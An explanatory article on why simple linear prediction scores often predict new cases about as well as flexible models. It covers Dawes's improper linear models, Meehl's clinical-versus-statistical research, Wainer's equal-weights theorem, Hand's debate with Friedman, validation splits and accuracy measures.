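# Simple and complex prediction models on new data: why linear scores often match nonlinear ones

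## What a linear score is and how prediction on new data is tested

A linear score is a weighted sum of recorded facts that people use to predict an outcome. Banks score loan applicants this way, and doctors use similar sums to estimate a patient's risk of disease. The recorded facts are the predictors, which computer scientists usually call features. The main alternative is a flexible model, such as a neural network or a large set of small decision trees added together. It can learn curves, thresholds and interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another.

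On new cases, a linear score often predicts about as well as a flexible model, and sometimes better, even though the flexible model can represent both straight-line and curved relationships. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) ask when a linear model might be less vulnerable than a flexible one to a change of setting. To answer that, we need to know what a flexible model adds, what counts as a new case, and how to measure accuracy.

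### A score with three predictors

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a linear score that predicted how highly the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students. It used each student's score on the GRE (a US admissions test), undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college. The example below uses the same three predictors with invented numbers, and it predicts a simpler outcome, whether the student finishes the degree.

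Test scores run in the hundreds and grades from 0 to 4, so the analyst first standardises each predictor by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of +1 then means one standard deviation above average on any predictor.

| Predictor | Applicant | Average | Standard deviation | Standardised value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 680 | 600 | 80 | +1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
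| Grades | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| College selectivity | 4 | 3 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The contributions add up to −0.1. Logistic regression, the usual way to turn such a sum into a probability, also adds a constant that sets the probability for an average applicant. If the constant is 0.6, the total is s = 0.5, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−s), or about 62%.

Suppose low grades matter less when they come from a selective college. A flexible model can learn this by, in effect, adding the term −0.6 × grades × selectivity. For this applicant the term is −0.6 × (−1.0) × 0.5 = +0.3, which raises the total to 0.8 and the probability to 69%. The model might also learn a threshold, such as an extra penalty for test scores under 520, or a curve that flattens for very high grades. If all these additions are zero, the model reduces to the linear score.

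Lin and colleagues point out that whether a score counts as linear depends on its list of predictors. A score that uses the logarithm of income instead of income is still linear, although its predictions follow a curve when plotted against income. A linear model can include quite a lot of curvature this way, provided the analyst knows which transformations to enter.

### Training data and three kinds of new data

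The cases that an analyst uses to fit a model are its training data, and the model's error on those cases is its training error. If two models are fitted only to minimize training error, and one is flexible enough to reproduce any fit the other can produce, its training error will be at least as low. A lookup table that stores every past student's record and result has a training error of zero, as long as no two students with identical records had different results, but it cannot predict the result of an applicant whose record is not in the table.

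So the error that matters is the error on cases not used to fit the model, but researchers do not always report it. *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research*, a review of prediction studies in six leading journals, reports that most studies developing a model gave its performance only on the development data, and that such figures are generally too optimistic. Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, found that five of 22 studies from 2022 and 2023 still reported no check on separate cases.

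New cases can be new in different ways:

- **A random held-out part of the same sample.** The analyst shuffles the records, fits the model on some and tests it on the rest. Both parts come from the same place and years and went through the same recording process.
- **A later period.** The analyst fits the model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones from the same source. This is closer to actual use, since anyone who uses a model to predict is applying it after its training data ended.
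- **Another environment.** An environment is the time, place, population, policy and measuring process from which data come. A later period changes the time, and perhaps little else. A different hospital or country can change nearly all of it at once. Medical researchers call a test of this kind external validation.

Costa and colleagues ran all three tests on a survey of 5,372 pregnant women in 13 countries. The models predicted each woman's score on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 30. Their errors ranged from 5.31 to 5.40 points with a random split, from 5.42 to 5.45 on a later period, and from 5.49 to 5.60 on a region left out of the training data. On any one test, the models' errors differed by at most 0.11 points, while the lowest and highest errors were both about 0.2 points larger on the new region than with the random split. The choice of test therefore mattered more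 than the choice of method, though both differences were small on a 30-point scale.

A random split misses this loss because the training and held-out records come from the same source. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to one scanner, and the scanner leaves a faint mark on its images. The mark predicts illness equally well in the training and held-out parts, but it is useless at the hospital across town. Lin and colleagues conclude that random splitting cannot settle whether a rule will stay useful elsewhere, however many records the analyst holds out.

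### AUC, calibration and squared error

There are several ways to score a set of predictions, and they can give conflicting results. For example, a model might estimate the probability that each of five students will finish their degree. It gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three who finish, and 0.6 and 0.2 to the two who do not.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) defines AUC, a measure of ranking, as the probability that a person with the event gets a higher estimate than a person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three finishers and two non-finishers can be paired in six ways. The finisher has the higher estimate in every pair except one, where the finisher has 0.4 and the non-finisher has 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

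Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The five predictions average 0.56 and 60% of the students finished, so the model is about right on average. A stricter check, which requires far more than five students, compares predictions with outcomes among students given similar probabilities. For example, about one in five of the students given a probability near 0.2 should finish.

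Squared error is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened, counting 1 for an event and 0 for no event. It is called the Brier score when the predictions are probabilities. The student with a prediction of 0.9 who finished has a squared difference of 0.01, and the student with a prediction of 0.6 who did not finish has one of 0.36. The average over all five students is 0.172, and lower is better.

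The table shows what happens if someone halves every prediction, and what a lazy forecaster gets by giving all five students the same 0.60.

| Predictions | AUC | Average prediction (60% finished) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.172 |
| Original, halved | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.293 |
| 0.60 for everyone | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.240 |

Halving the probabilities doesn't change their ranking, so the AUC stays the same, but the probabilities are now badly wrong and the squared error is worse than the lazy forecaster's. Squared error depends on both ranking and calibration, so it is a reasonable overall measure, but a poor score can leave unclear which of the two went wrong. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) notes that squared error may favour a badly calibrated model with good ranking over a better calibrated one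 with average ranking, and suggests looking at the two separately.

The review *Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy* found that most models still ranked patients adequately by risk in new datasets. Few of the validation studies checked calibration, and those that did found that the predicted probabilities did not match the observed rates.

The choice of measure also affects how close a linear score and a flexible model appear. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that newer methods beat simple ones by margins too small to last in real use. Jerome Friedman replied in a *Comment* that older methods do often match newer ones, especially on error rate, the share of cases a model misclassifies. With a cutoff at 0.5, predictions of 0.55 and 0.95 lead to the same decision, so a model can give poor probabilities and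 still make few errors. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that modern methods may rank cases better in some problems, but thought that changing populations would reduce that gain too.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

Writers who defend simple models often cite three bodies of research as if they were one. The first compares a formula with human judgement, the second compares rough weights with fitted weights, and the third compares a linear score with a flexible model.

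The research comparing formulas with human judgement is the oldest and by far the best known. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed it in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In one of the studies, by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors predicted the grades of 162 new students using interviews, test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page personal record. A clerk made predictions with an equation that used only two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, both of which the counsellors also had. For men, the clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 with grades, against 0.35 for the counsellors'. For women, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.70 for the clerk and 0.69 for the counsellors.

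Meehl counted 16 to 20 such studies (quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the exception came from a statistical error and was really a tie. Meehl was cautious about generalizing, since nearly all the studies dealt with success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis.

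Later, broader evidence supports the same conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl report that 64 of these studies clearly favoured the formula, 64 found the two roughly level and 8 favoured the clinicians. A clear advantage meant a gap about as large as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula did.

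Experts are still needed to choose the predictors and often to code them. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that the formula's success follows almost by definition from how researchers evaluate predictions. If they judge predictions by their average accuracy, and the future resembles the past, the best prediction for everyone with the same recorded data depends only on how often the outcome occurs among such people. In Meehl's example, a clinician may notice that a man who goes to the cinema nearly every Friday has just broken his leg, but such cases affect the average only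 if they are common enough.

This argument does not require the formula to be linear. A neural network also applies a fixed procedure, and the formulas in the meta-analysis ranged from a single cutoff on one variable to pattern-recognition programs. Meehl's result and the work of Grove and colleagues are therefore evidence only about how formulas compare with human judgement. The meta-analysis's closest evidence on linearity is a side finding that formulas with interactions did better against clinicians than formulas without them. The difference was only about two percentage points once Grove and Meehl set aside one very large study. This evidence is also indirect, because it compares each kind of formula with clinicians and not with the other kind.

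An analyst can fit the weights of a linear score to past outcomes or choose them, for instance by giving every standardised predictor the same weight. Dawes calls a score with chosen weights an improper linear model, and found that it often predicts about as well as one with fitted weights. Because both scores are linear, comparing them shows how much precise weights improve prediction, but not whether a curve or an interaction would improve it.

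Only the comparison of a linear score with a flexible model is directly relevant to why linear scores often match nonlinear ones. Both are formulas that an analyst fits to the same data. The evidence from this comparison is more recent and much less one-sided than Meehl's, although Lin and colleagues cite a review of clinical prediction in which machine learning did not consistently beat logistic regression.

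### Fitting the sample and fitting its conditions

The argument for expecting a flexible model to lose its advantage comes in two parts, which need different tests and have different remedies.

One part is overfitting, which Hand defines as following the training sample so closely that the model departs from the wider distribution the sample came from. For example, the training data might contain five students with low grades from very selective colleges, four of whom happen to finish. A flexible model may treat this as an interaction between grades and selectivity, but another five students from the same colleges and years would probably not show the same pattern. Testing on randomly held-out data can catch the mistake, and more training data tends to correct it.

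The other part is overfitting to the conditions the sample came from. Suppose the interaction was real because the selective colleges graded harshly in those years, so a 3.3 from one of them indicated a strong student. The interaction would still appear in a million records from the same years, and in any random split of them. If the colleges then relaxed their grading, the interaction would start to produce errors, even though the model had described its training population correctly.

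Hand shows something like this with personal loans from a large UK bank. He fitted a linear rule and a decision tree to 2,500 early customers and applied both to other customers, in order of arrival, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, even on customers it had not been fitted to, so its lead did not come only from chance patterns in the sample. The lead then faded, and little of it remained by around the 40,000th customer. These were two-year loans, so the bank would have reached roughly that customer before it knew how the early loans turned out and could fit the tree.

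Hand argues that the broad features of a population, which a simple rule captures, are more likely to last than the fine ones. This is plausible, but one bank's loans are weak evidence for a general rule. Lin and colleagues claim only that a linear score is safer when the patterns that change are mainly the curves, thresholds and interactions it leaves out. If the curves are stable, leaving them out only reduces accuracy. A linear score can also go wrong when the patterns it includes change. If all colleges grade more generously and grades no longer distinguish between students, the score will be wrong because it still gives grades a weight of 0.8.

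## Why a weighted sum with rough weights captures most of the signal

A linear score can miss part of the signal because its weights are wrong or because the real relationship is curved. Often neither error loses much of the signal, and simple arithmetic shows why, as well as when the loss is large.

### Getting the weights wrong

Suppose the best linear score for some outcome is X + 2Y, where X and Y are standardised predictors, and an analyst gets the weights the wrong way round and uses 2X + Y. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the two scores have a covariance of 4 + 5r, and each has a variance of 5 + 4r. The correlation between the scores is therefore

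(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

When X and Y are unrelated, this comes to 0.80, a figure that Dawes also gives. When r is 0.5, it rises to 0.93.

The correlation between any weighted sum and the outcome equals the correlation between the best linear score of the same predictors and the outcome, multiplied by the correlation between the two scores. This is because the best score's errors are uncorrelated with every predictor, since otherwise a change of weights would reduce them. Suppose the best score for two standardized predictors is X + 2Y, and it correlates 0.50 with the outcome. Then 2X + Y correlates 0.40 with the outcome if X and Y are uncorrelated, and 0.46 if their correlation is 0.5.

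The two scores agree less when X and Y are negatively correlated. At r = −0.5 the scores correlate only 0.50, and at r = −0.8 they don't correlate at all. Because X tends to be high when Y is low, X and Y largely cancel in a sum that gives both a positive weight, and what remains depends on the exact weights.

Psychologists call this insensitivity to weights the flat maximum. If we plot accuracy against the weight on one predictor, the top of the curve is nearly flat, because the loss grows with the square of the error in the weight. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gives the simplest case, a single standardised predictor that correlates 0.9 with the outcome. The best weight is 0.9, which explains 81% of the variance, and any weight between 0.8 and 1.0 still explains at least 80%. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) considers a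 much larger error. If the true correlation is 0.71 and the analyst believes it is 0.41, the average squared error rises by only about a fifth.

### How far equal weights can stray

Hand derives a lower bound on the correlation between a score with equal weights, the most common rough choice, and a score with any other set of non-negative weights. The bound applies when the predictors are standardised and their signs are reversed where necessary so that no true weight is negative. For each predictor, Hand averages its correlations with all the predictors, including its correlation of 1 with itself. The smallest of these averages is the lower bound.

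The proof starts by scaling both sets of weights to add up to 1. Each score is then an average of standardised predictors, so its standard deviation can't be above 1. This means the correlation between the two scores is at least as large as their covariance, as long as the covariance is positive. The covariance with the equally weighted score is a weighted average of the numbers just described, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them.

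With three predictors that all correlate 0.5 with each other, the floor is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.67. Actual weights give much higher correlations. If the true weights are 3, 2 and 1, the correctly weighted sum has a variance of 25, the equally weighted sum has a variance of 6, and their covariance is 12, so their correlation is 12 / √150, or 0.98. Even if only one of the three predictors has a nonzero true weight, the correlation is 0.82.

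More predictors make the weights matter even less, provided the predictors are positively correlated. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a version of this in 1938. As Wainer summarises it, with enough such predictors virtually any combination of them gives the same prediction. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, supplies a formula for the squared correlation between a weighted and an equally weighted score:

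1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

Here v is the standard deviation of the true weights divided by their mean, so it measures how unequal they are. α measures the predictors' internal consistency. For k standardised predictors with an average correlation of c, it equals kc / (1 + (k − 1)c), and it approaches 1 as the number of predictors grows. The formula for the squared correlation between the scores is exact when all pairs of predictors correlate equally, and approximate otherwise. For weights of 3, 2 and 1 it gives 0.96, so the correlation is 0.98. With 30 predictors, ten at each of these weights, the correlation rises to 0.997.

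Rough weights work better when the predictors are correlated, but correlation is not essential. A commenter on the forum post *The robust beauty of improper linear models* calculated that equal weights with the correct signs give a score that has a correlation of about 0.80 (the square root of 2/π) with the best score. This assumes a large number of uncorrelated predictors whose true weights have known signs and random sizes, drawn from a normal distribution.

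Rozeboom also describes two cases where equal weights can do badly. A few true weights may be ten times the size of the others, which makes v large, or the predictors may fall into clusters. Suppose the predictors are age and nine almost identical blood pressure readings, age is unrelated to blood pressure, and the best score would give the two equal importance. Equal weights on all ten predictors give blood pressure nine times the importance of age, and the correlation with the best score drops to 0.78. Most people would average the nine readings first, but they might miss less obvious duplicates.

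### Wainer's theorem and its corrections

Wainer's equal weights theorem, the best-known result in this area, assumes k standardised, uncorrelated predictors with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer calculated that if an analyst gives every predictor a weight of 0.5, the expected loss is less than k/96 of the outcome's variance, or about 3% for three predictors. He concluded that people very rarely need unequal weights if they only want to predict.

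Wainer's figure should be twice as large. Pijl and Nijsse give it as k/48 in their 1977 Dutch paper, *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses*. The loss from one predictor is the average squared distance between its true weight and 0.5. Wainer added up the squared distances over the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 but forgot to divide by its length, 0.5.

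A more serious problem is that the theorem's assumptions almost never hold. When predictors are uncorrelated, the best score explains a share of the variance equal to the sum of its squared weights. Four weights of 0.5 would explain 4 × 0.25, or 100%, and four unequal weights averaging 0.5 would explain more than 100%, which is impossible. Rozeboom therefore points out that the theorem can apply to three predictors at most. Even then, the outcome has to be far more predictable than all but a few outcomes in psychology or medicine. With true weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, for example, the best score explains 83% of the variance and equal weights explain 75%.

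Wainer's result holds in absolute terms for any range of weights 0.5 wide, as he thought, but for true weights between 0 and 0.5 the loss is a quarter of the variance the best score explains. Rozeboom's formula shows that the relative loss depends on the ratio of the weights' spread to their average, which was low in the range Wainer used.

Rozeboom, who credits J. E. Laughlin with correcting the theorem in 1978, accepts a weaker but better supported claim than Wainer's advice to drop unequal weights altogether. If the predictors are fairly numerous and at least moderately correlated, an analyst can round good weights to a few whole numbers, such as 0, ±1, ±2, ±3 and ±4, and the score will hardly change. Working out a second digit is generally wasted effort.

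Pijl and Nijsse tested equal weights and rounded weights on Dutch school records. They used two or three predictors, such as test scores and IQ, to predict which type of secondary school a pupil would reach. Equal weights usually lost little accuracy, although in two of the regressions the loss was more than 6% of the variance. Rounding the weights to two decimal places made almost no difference, but rounding to one decimal place often reduced accuracy seriously. Many predictors had a wide range of points and so had small weights per point, and rounding any weight under 0.05 to zero removed that predictor from the score. All these comparisons used the same pupils as the original fit, so they isolate the effect of the rounding and leave out any benefit from avoiding overfitting.

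### Dawes's comparisons

Dawes compared how well fitted, equal and random weights predicted real outcomes. For the random weights, he and Bernard Corrigan chose the sign of each weight in advance and drew its size from a normal distribution, 10,000 times for each study. The table gives the correlation of each score with the outcome.

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
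|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | – | 3 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Dawes counts five studies because he counts two groups of judges separately, one in Illinois and one in Oregon, although both predicted the grades of the same 90 students. For comparing weights, these two studies provide only one data set.

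At Illinois, the ten predictors included aptitude tests, college grades and ratings by other students. Equal weights predicted the students' grades slightly better than fitted weights did on new cases. At Oregon, where the outcome was the faculty's later opinion of its graduate students, equal weights did better by a wider margin, 0.48 to 0.38. Both samples were small, so estimation error made the fitted weights less accurate. The last column, where the fitted weights are tested on the same cases used to fit them, shows how well they might have done without that error.

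The psychiatric patients are the exception. The task was to predict from 11 personality questionnaire scores whether a patient would later be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. On new cases, fitted weights reached a correlation of 0.46 (21% of variance explained) and equal weights only 0.34 (12%). The identical figures in the last two columns suggest that 861 patients were enough to nearly eliminate estimation error.

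Equal weights did worse on the patients than sample size alone explains. Dividing the equal-weight score's correlation with the outcome by the best score's gives the correlation between the two scores. It is 0.87 for the Illinois grades and 0.89 for the faculty ratings, but only 0.74 for the patients. This is probably because the patients' scales predict in different directions: according to Dawes, patients were more likely to be psychotic if they scored high for schizophrenia and paranoia and low for depression. If troubled patients tend to score high on all three scales, reversing the depression scale makes it correlate negatively with the other two. Sums such as X + 2Y and 2X + Y stop agreeing when X and Y are negatively correlated.

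Equal weights work well in place of fitted ones when the predictors broadly agree, but poorly when the useful information lies in the differences between them. In election forecasting, the predictors usually do broadly agree. *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, which draws on nine US election models, reports that including all the relevant variables matters more than weighting them well when the data are small and noisy.

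### When a straight line fits a curve

A weighted sum leaves out curves, thresholds and interactions, even with the best weights. How much accuracy this loses depends mostly on whether each predictor consistently raises or consistently lowers the outcome.

Dawes calls a relationship conditionally monotone if you can scale every predictor so that higher values predict a higher outcome, whatever the values of the other predictors. The other predictors can change the strength of the effect but not its direction. In the earlier admissions example, an interaction made grades matter less at selective colleges. The effect of one standard deviation in grades was 0.8 − 0.6 × selectivity, which is positive until a college is 1.33 standard deviations more selective than average. Beyond that point, better grades would predict a worse result, so the relationship is conditionally monotone for most applicants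 but not all.

Linear scores do well on conditionally monotone relationships because a straight line can roughly follow any curve that keeps rising. The best linear approximation is the weighted sum with the smallest average squared error over the population, so it depends on both the shape of the relationship and how the cases are distributed.

A pure interaction shows how much this matters. Let the outcome be the product XY, with X and Y independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. We can rewrite the product as

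XY = 0.5X + 0.5Y − 0.25 + (X − 0.5)(Y − 0.5)

The first three terms form a linear score with a variance of 6/144. The remaining term has a variance of 1/144 and is uncorrelated with the score. The linear score therefore explains 6/7 of the variance in the product, or about 86%, even though the formula for the outcome is purely an interaction.

If X and Y are instead spread evenly from −1 to 1, both averages are zero, so the linear terms vanish and the best linear score explains none of the variation in the product. A higher X raises the product when Y is positive and lowers it when Y is negative, so on average X has no effect. The table gives the same calculation for other shapes.

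| Outcome | Range of each predictor | Share of variance a linear score explains |
|---|---|---|
| Product XY | 1 to 2 | 98% |
| Product XY | 0 to 1 | 86% |
| Product XY | −1 to 1 | 0% |
| Square of X | 0 to 1 | 94% |
| Square of X | −1 to 1 | 0% |
| Jump from 0 to 1 at the midpoint of X | 0 to 1 | 75% |

These percentages describe the predictable part of an outcome. If the product XY accounts for 30% of the variance in an outcome and chance accounts for the rest, a linear score explains about 26% when X and Y range from 0 to 1. A flexible model that learned the interaction perfectly would explain about 4 percentage points more.

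Dawes reports that he and Len Rorer used a computer to generate outcomes from various nonlinear but conditionally monotone models, and that linear scores approximated those outcomes closely.

In 1961, Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson ran a laboratory version of the product example, which is the source of the ellipses in Dawes's table. They drew ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and greyness, and gave each one a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for the three features. This formula has three interactions and no separate term for any feature. People estimated the value of each ellipse and learned the correct answer after every trial. Their estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values on average, while a plain sum of the three features correlated 0.97.

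The arithmetic above gives nearly the same figure, a correlation of 0.96 between the sum and the formula, if the three features are independent and evenly distributed from 0 to 1. The experiment is good evidence that a sum can approximate this kind of interaction. It doesn't show how often real outcomes follow such a formula, because the experimenters chose this one.

### Putting the curve into the predictors

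Recording income as a logarithm, as in the earlier example, lets a linear score follow a curve. Logarithms can also remove an interaction. Because log(XY) = log X + log Y, a relationship in which positive predictors are multiplied becomes exactly linear when the analyst takes logarithms of both the predictors and the outcome.

Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, makes the same point about goods. A left shoe is worth little without a right one, so left and right shoes do not add separately to the value of a wardrobe, though the number of pairs may well add to it. Similarly, Dawes observes that predictors without a consistent direction usually have a single best value, so they are easy to convert into distances from that value. To predict comfort, for example, one could replace room temperature with its distance from 21 degrees.

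Dawes recounts a dispute about bankruptcy predictions that shows how much the coding can matter. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to judge from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. He then fitted a linear model to each officer's judgements and used the model in place of the officer. The officer did better than the model in 77% of cases. Lewis Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values. He rescaled them to be closer to a normal distribution, then fitted the same type of model to the same judgements of the same firms. This time, 72% of the models did better than the officers.

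The most accurate method Dawes mentions for these firms was a single number, the ratio of assets to liabilities. It classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly (80%), compared with an average of 74% for the loan officers and about 78% for fitted linear models on new cases. The two-point gap between the ratio and the fitted models is about one firm, so they performed about equally well. But the ratio involves division, which a weighted sum of assets and liabilities can only approximate.

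Doctors measure creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to judge how well the kidneys are filtering. Because the same level can reflect different kidney function in different people, laboratories convert it into an estimated filtration rate. The standard American equation of 2021 raises creatinine to a power that changes at a threshold, which differs for men and women, and multiplies the result by a factor that shrinks with each year of age. At a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL, the estimated rate is about 65 for a man of 40 and about 51 for a man of 80. A risk score that adds this rate to other predictors is linear in form, yet it includes a curve, a threshold and interactions that kidney specialists worked out beforehand.

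If a linear model and a flexible model both receive predictors like this one, the flexible model has less left to learn, and a tie reflects the choices of the people who prepared the data as much as the outcome itself. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand suggests that real data rarely show the checkerboard patterns that defeat linear methods because people include a predictor when they expect it to be higher in one group than in the other. Choosing a set of variables that separate the groups only in some intricate combination would take extraordinary insight.

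Analysts can also add interactions to a linear score by hand. Robert Stine, in another *Comment* on Hand's article, describes a regression that he and Dean Foster built to predict bankruptcy. It did as well as elaborate decision trees, but its predictions were much worse without its interactions. Stine argues that an analyst who considers only simple models will never find out that an interaction was needed.

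### Diminishing returns

Hand argues more generally that modelling usually starts with the largest patterns in the data and moves on to smaller ones, so each refinement has less left to explain. Suppose every predictor correlates 0.5 with the outcome and 0.5 with every other predictor. By Hand's formula, the first explains 25% of the variance, the second adds 8.3 percentage points, the third 4.2 and the fourth 2.5. The gains shrink, even though all the predictors are equally good, because each new one largely duplicates information already in the model.

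Gains don't always shrink as predictors are added. Stine constructs four predictors, all equally correlated with the outcome, whose errors cancel when all four are added together. As they enter the model one by one, the variance explained rises from 3% to 11%, 24% and finally 100%. Stine doesn't claim that such data are common, and Hand replies that gains usually do shrink in practice. Stine's perfect prediction is an equally weighted sum, so his example is a reason not to stop adding predictors too early, but it isn't evidence against linear scores.

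Jerome Friedman raises a different objection in his *Comment*. He points out that extra correlated predictors add little under any method, so the example with equal correlations can't show that linear methods are enough. Showing that would require results from models of increasing complexity.

In 1993, Robert Holte tested rules that use only one variable. Each rule divides its variable into ranges and predicts the most common class in each range. On most of the data sets he tried, these rules were only about 3 percentage points less accurate than the trees grown by a leading program of the time. Holte's *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006) reports accuracies on 15 data sets for three kinds of tree. A tree with no levels always predicts the most common class, a tree with one level splits on one variable, and a tree with two levels can split again within each branch.

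The first level raised accuracy by 16.6 percentage points on average, and the second by another 5.4, but the gains varied widely. On three data sets the first level made predictions slightly worse, and on four the second level raised accuracy by more than the first had. In one of those four, accuracy went from 52% to 66% and then to 87%. A second level can add a new variable, an interaction or both, so we can't tell from these gains which was missing. Holte recommends starting with the simplest rule and moving to a more complex one only if it proves inadequate, because nobody can tell in advance how much of the structure the simplest rule will capture.

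One-variable rules use thresholds, so they aren't linear scores, but they are evidence that crude models can predict well, whatever their form. In Hogarth and Karelaia's analysis, whether one variable can beat an equally weighted sum or a fitted regression depends on how much the predictors differ in usefulness, how strongly they correlate, and how many cases there are for each predictor.

### Hand's ten data sets

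Hand's own evidence concerns linear discriminant analysis, an old method that looks for weighted sums that separate the class averages. He picked ten data sets at random from a larger collection and found the lowest published error rate he could for each. He then compared how much the linear method and the best published result each improved on always predicting the most common class, and calculated the linear method's improvement as a share of the best result's.

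| Data set | Error, most common class | Error, linear method | Error, best method | Share of improvement achieved | Linear errors per error of best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| House votes | 38.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Vehicle | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Satellite image | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
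| Heart, Cleveland | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Splice | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Waveform | 66.7% | 0.4% | 0.35% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Led7 | 90.0% | 26.5% | 26.5% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Breast, Wisconsin | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% | 1.5 |

The share was at least 85% everywhere and above 90% on seven of the ten. (The waveform figures look like a slip. These are simulated data on which even the best possible rule misclassifies about 14% of cases.)

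Friedman saw the same numbers as a defeat for the linear method, which made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of the data sets and nearly six times as many on the segmentation data. Hand had remarked that when both error rates are low, such ratios reflect only a small proportion of cases. Friedman answered that if a zip code reader makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail. He had yet to see a problem where costs followed Hand's measure. Stine likewise thought that cutting the segmentation error from 8.3% to 1.4% might be worth a lot of money.

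Both readings have a bias. Hand's percentages measure improvement over a very weak baseline, which is always guessing the most common class. That rule is wrong three times out of four on the segmentation data, so almost any sensible method would achieve a large share of the improvement. Friedman's ratios, as he acknowledges, depend on choosing the best result from many attempts on the same data, which favours whichever method was lucky. He could not say how large that effect was. It would have to be enormous to explain the segmentation result, but it could account for much of the gap on the Pima data, where the two methods were only 2.3 percentage points apart.

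In the *Rejoinder*, Hand compared the disagreement to whether a glass is half full or half empty, and conceded the example of zip codes. Handwritten digits change little from year to year, so the ratio of errors may be the right measure there. Where populations change quickly, he wouldn't put much trust in even a tenfold reduction from one error in 1,000 to one in 10,000, because a slight shift in the cases could outweigh it. He also suspected that he and Friedman had learned from different problems. Friedman's examples came from science and engineering, where the underlying laws tend to stay the same, while his own came from credit scoring and fraud detection.

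## How flexible models learn chance patterns in small samples

A linear score often leaves out only a small part of the signal. A flexible model can recover that part, but it has to estimate the extra curves, thresholds and interactions from a finite sample, and every estimate contains some error. It predicts new cases from the same environment better than the linear score only if the patterns it adds improve accuracy more than the errors in estimating them reduce it.

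### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine that an analyst draws many samples of the same size from one environment and fits the same kind of model to each. Take a new case, and let f be the true average outcome among all cases with the same predictor values. The prediction for this case, g, differs from sample to sample, and ḡ is its average. The actual outcome is f plus a chance deviation e, which averages zero. The error of a prediction is then

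outcome − g = e + (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and some cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because e has nothing to do with the training sample and ḡ − g averages zero across samples. This leaves

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the average of e², which no model can reduce with these predictors. Bias is f − ḡ, which is how far this kind of model is off on average. Variance is the average of (g − ḡ)², which measures how much the prediction depends on the sample the analyst drew.

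Suppose the true average is 10. One method predicts 8 whatever the sample, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0. Another predicts 7, 10 or 13 equally often, so it has no bias but a variance of 6. The first method has the lower expected squared error, even though its prediction is always wrong.

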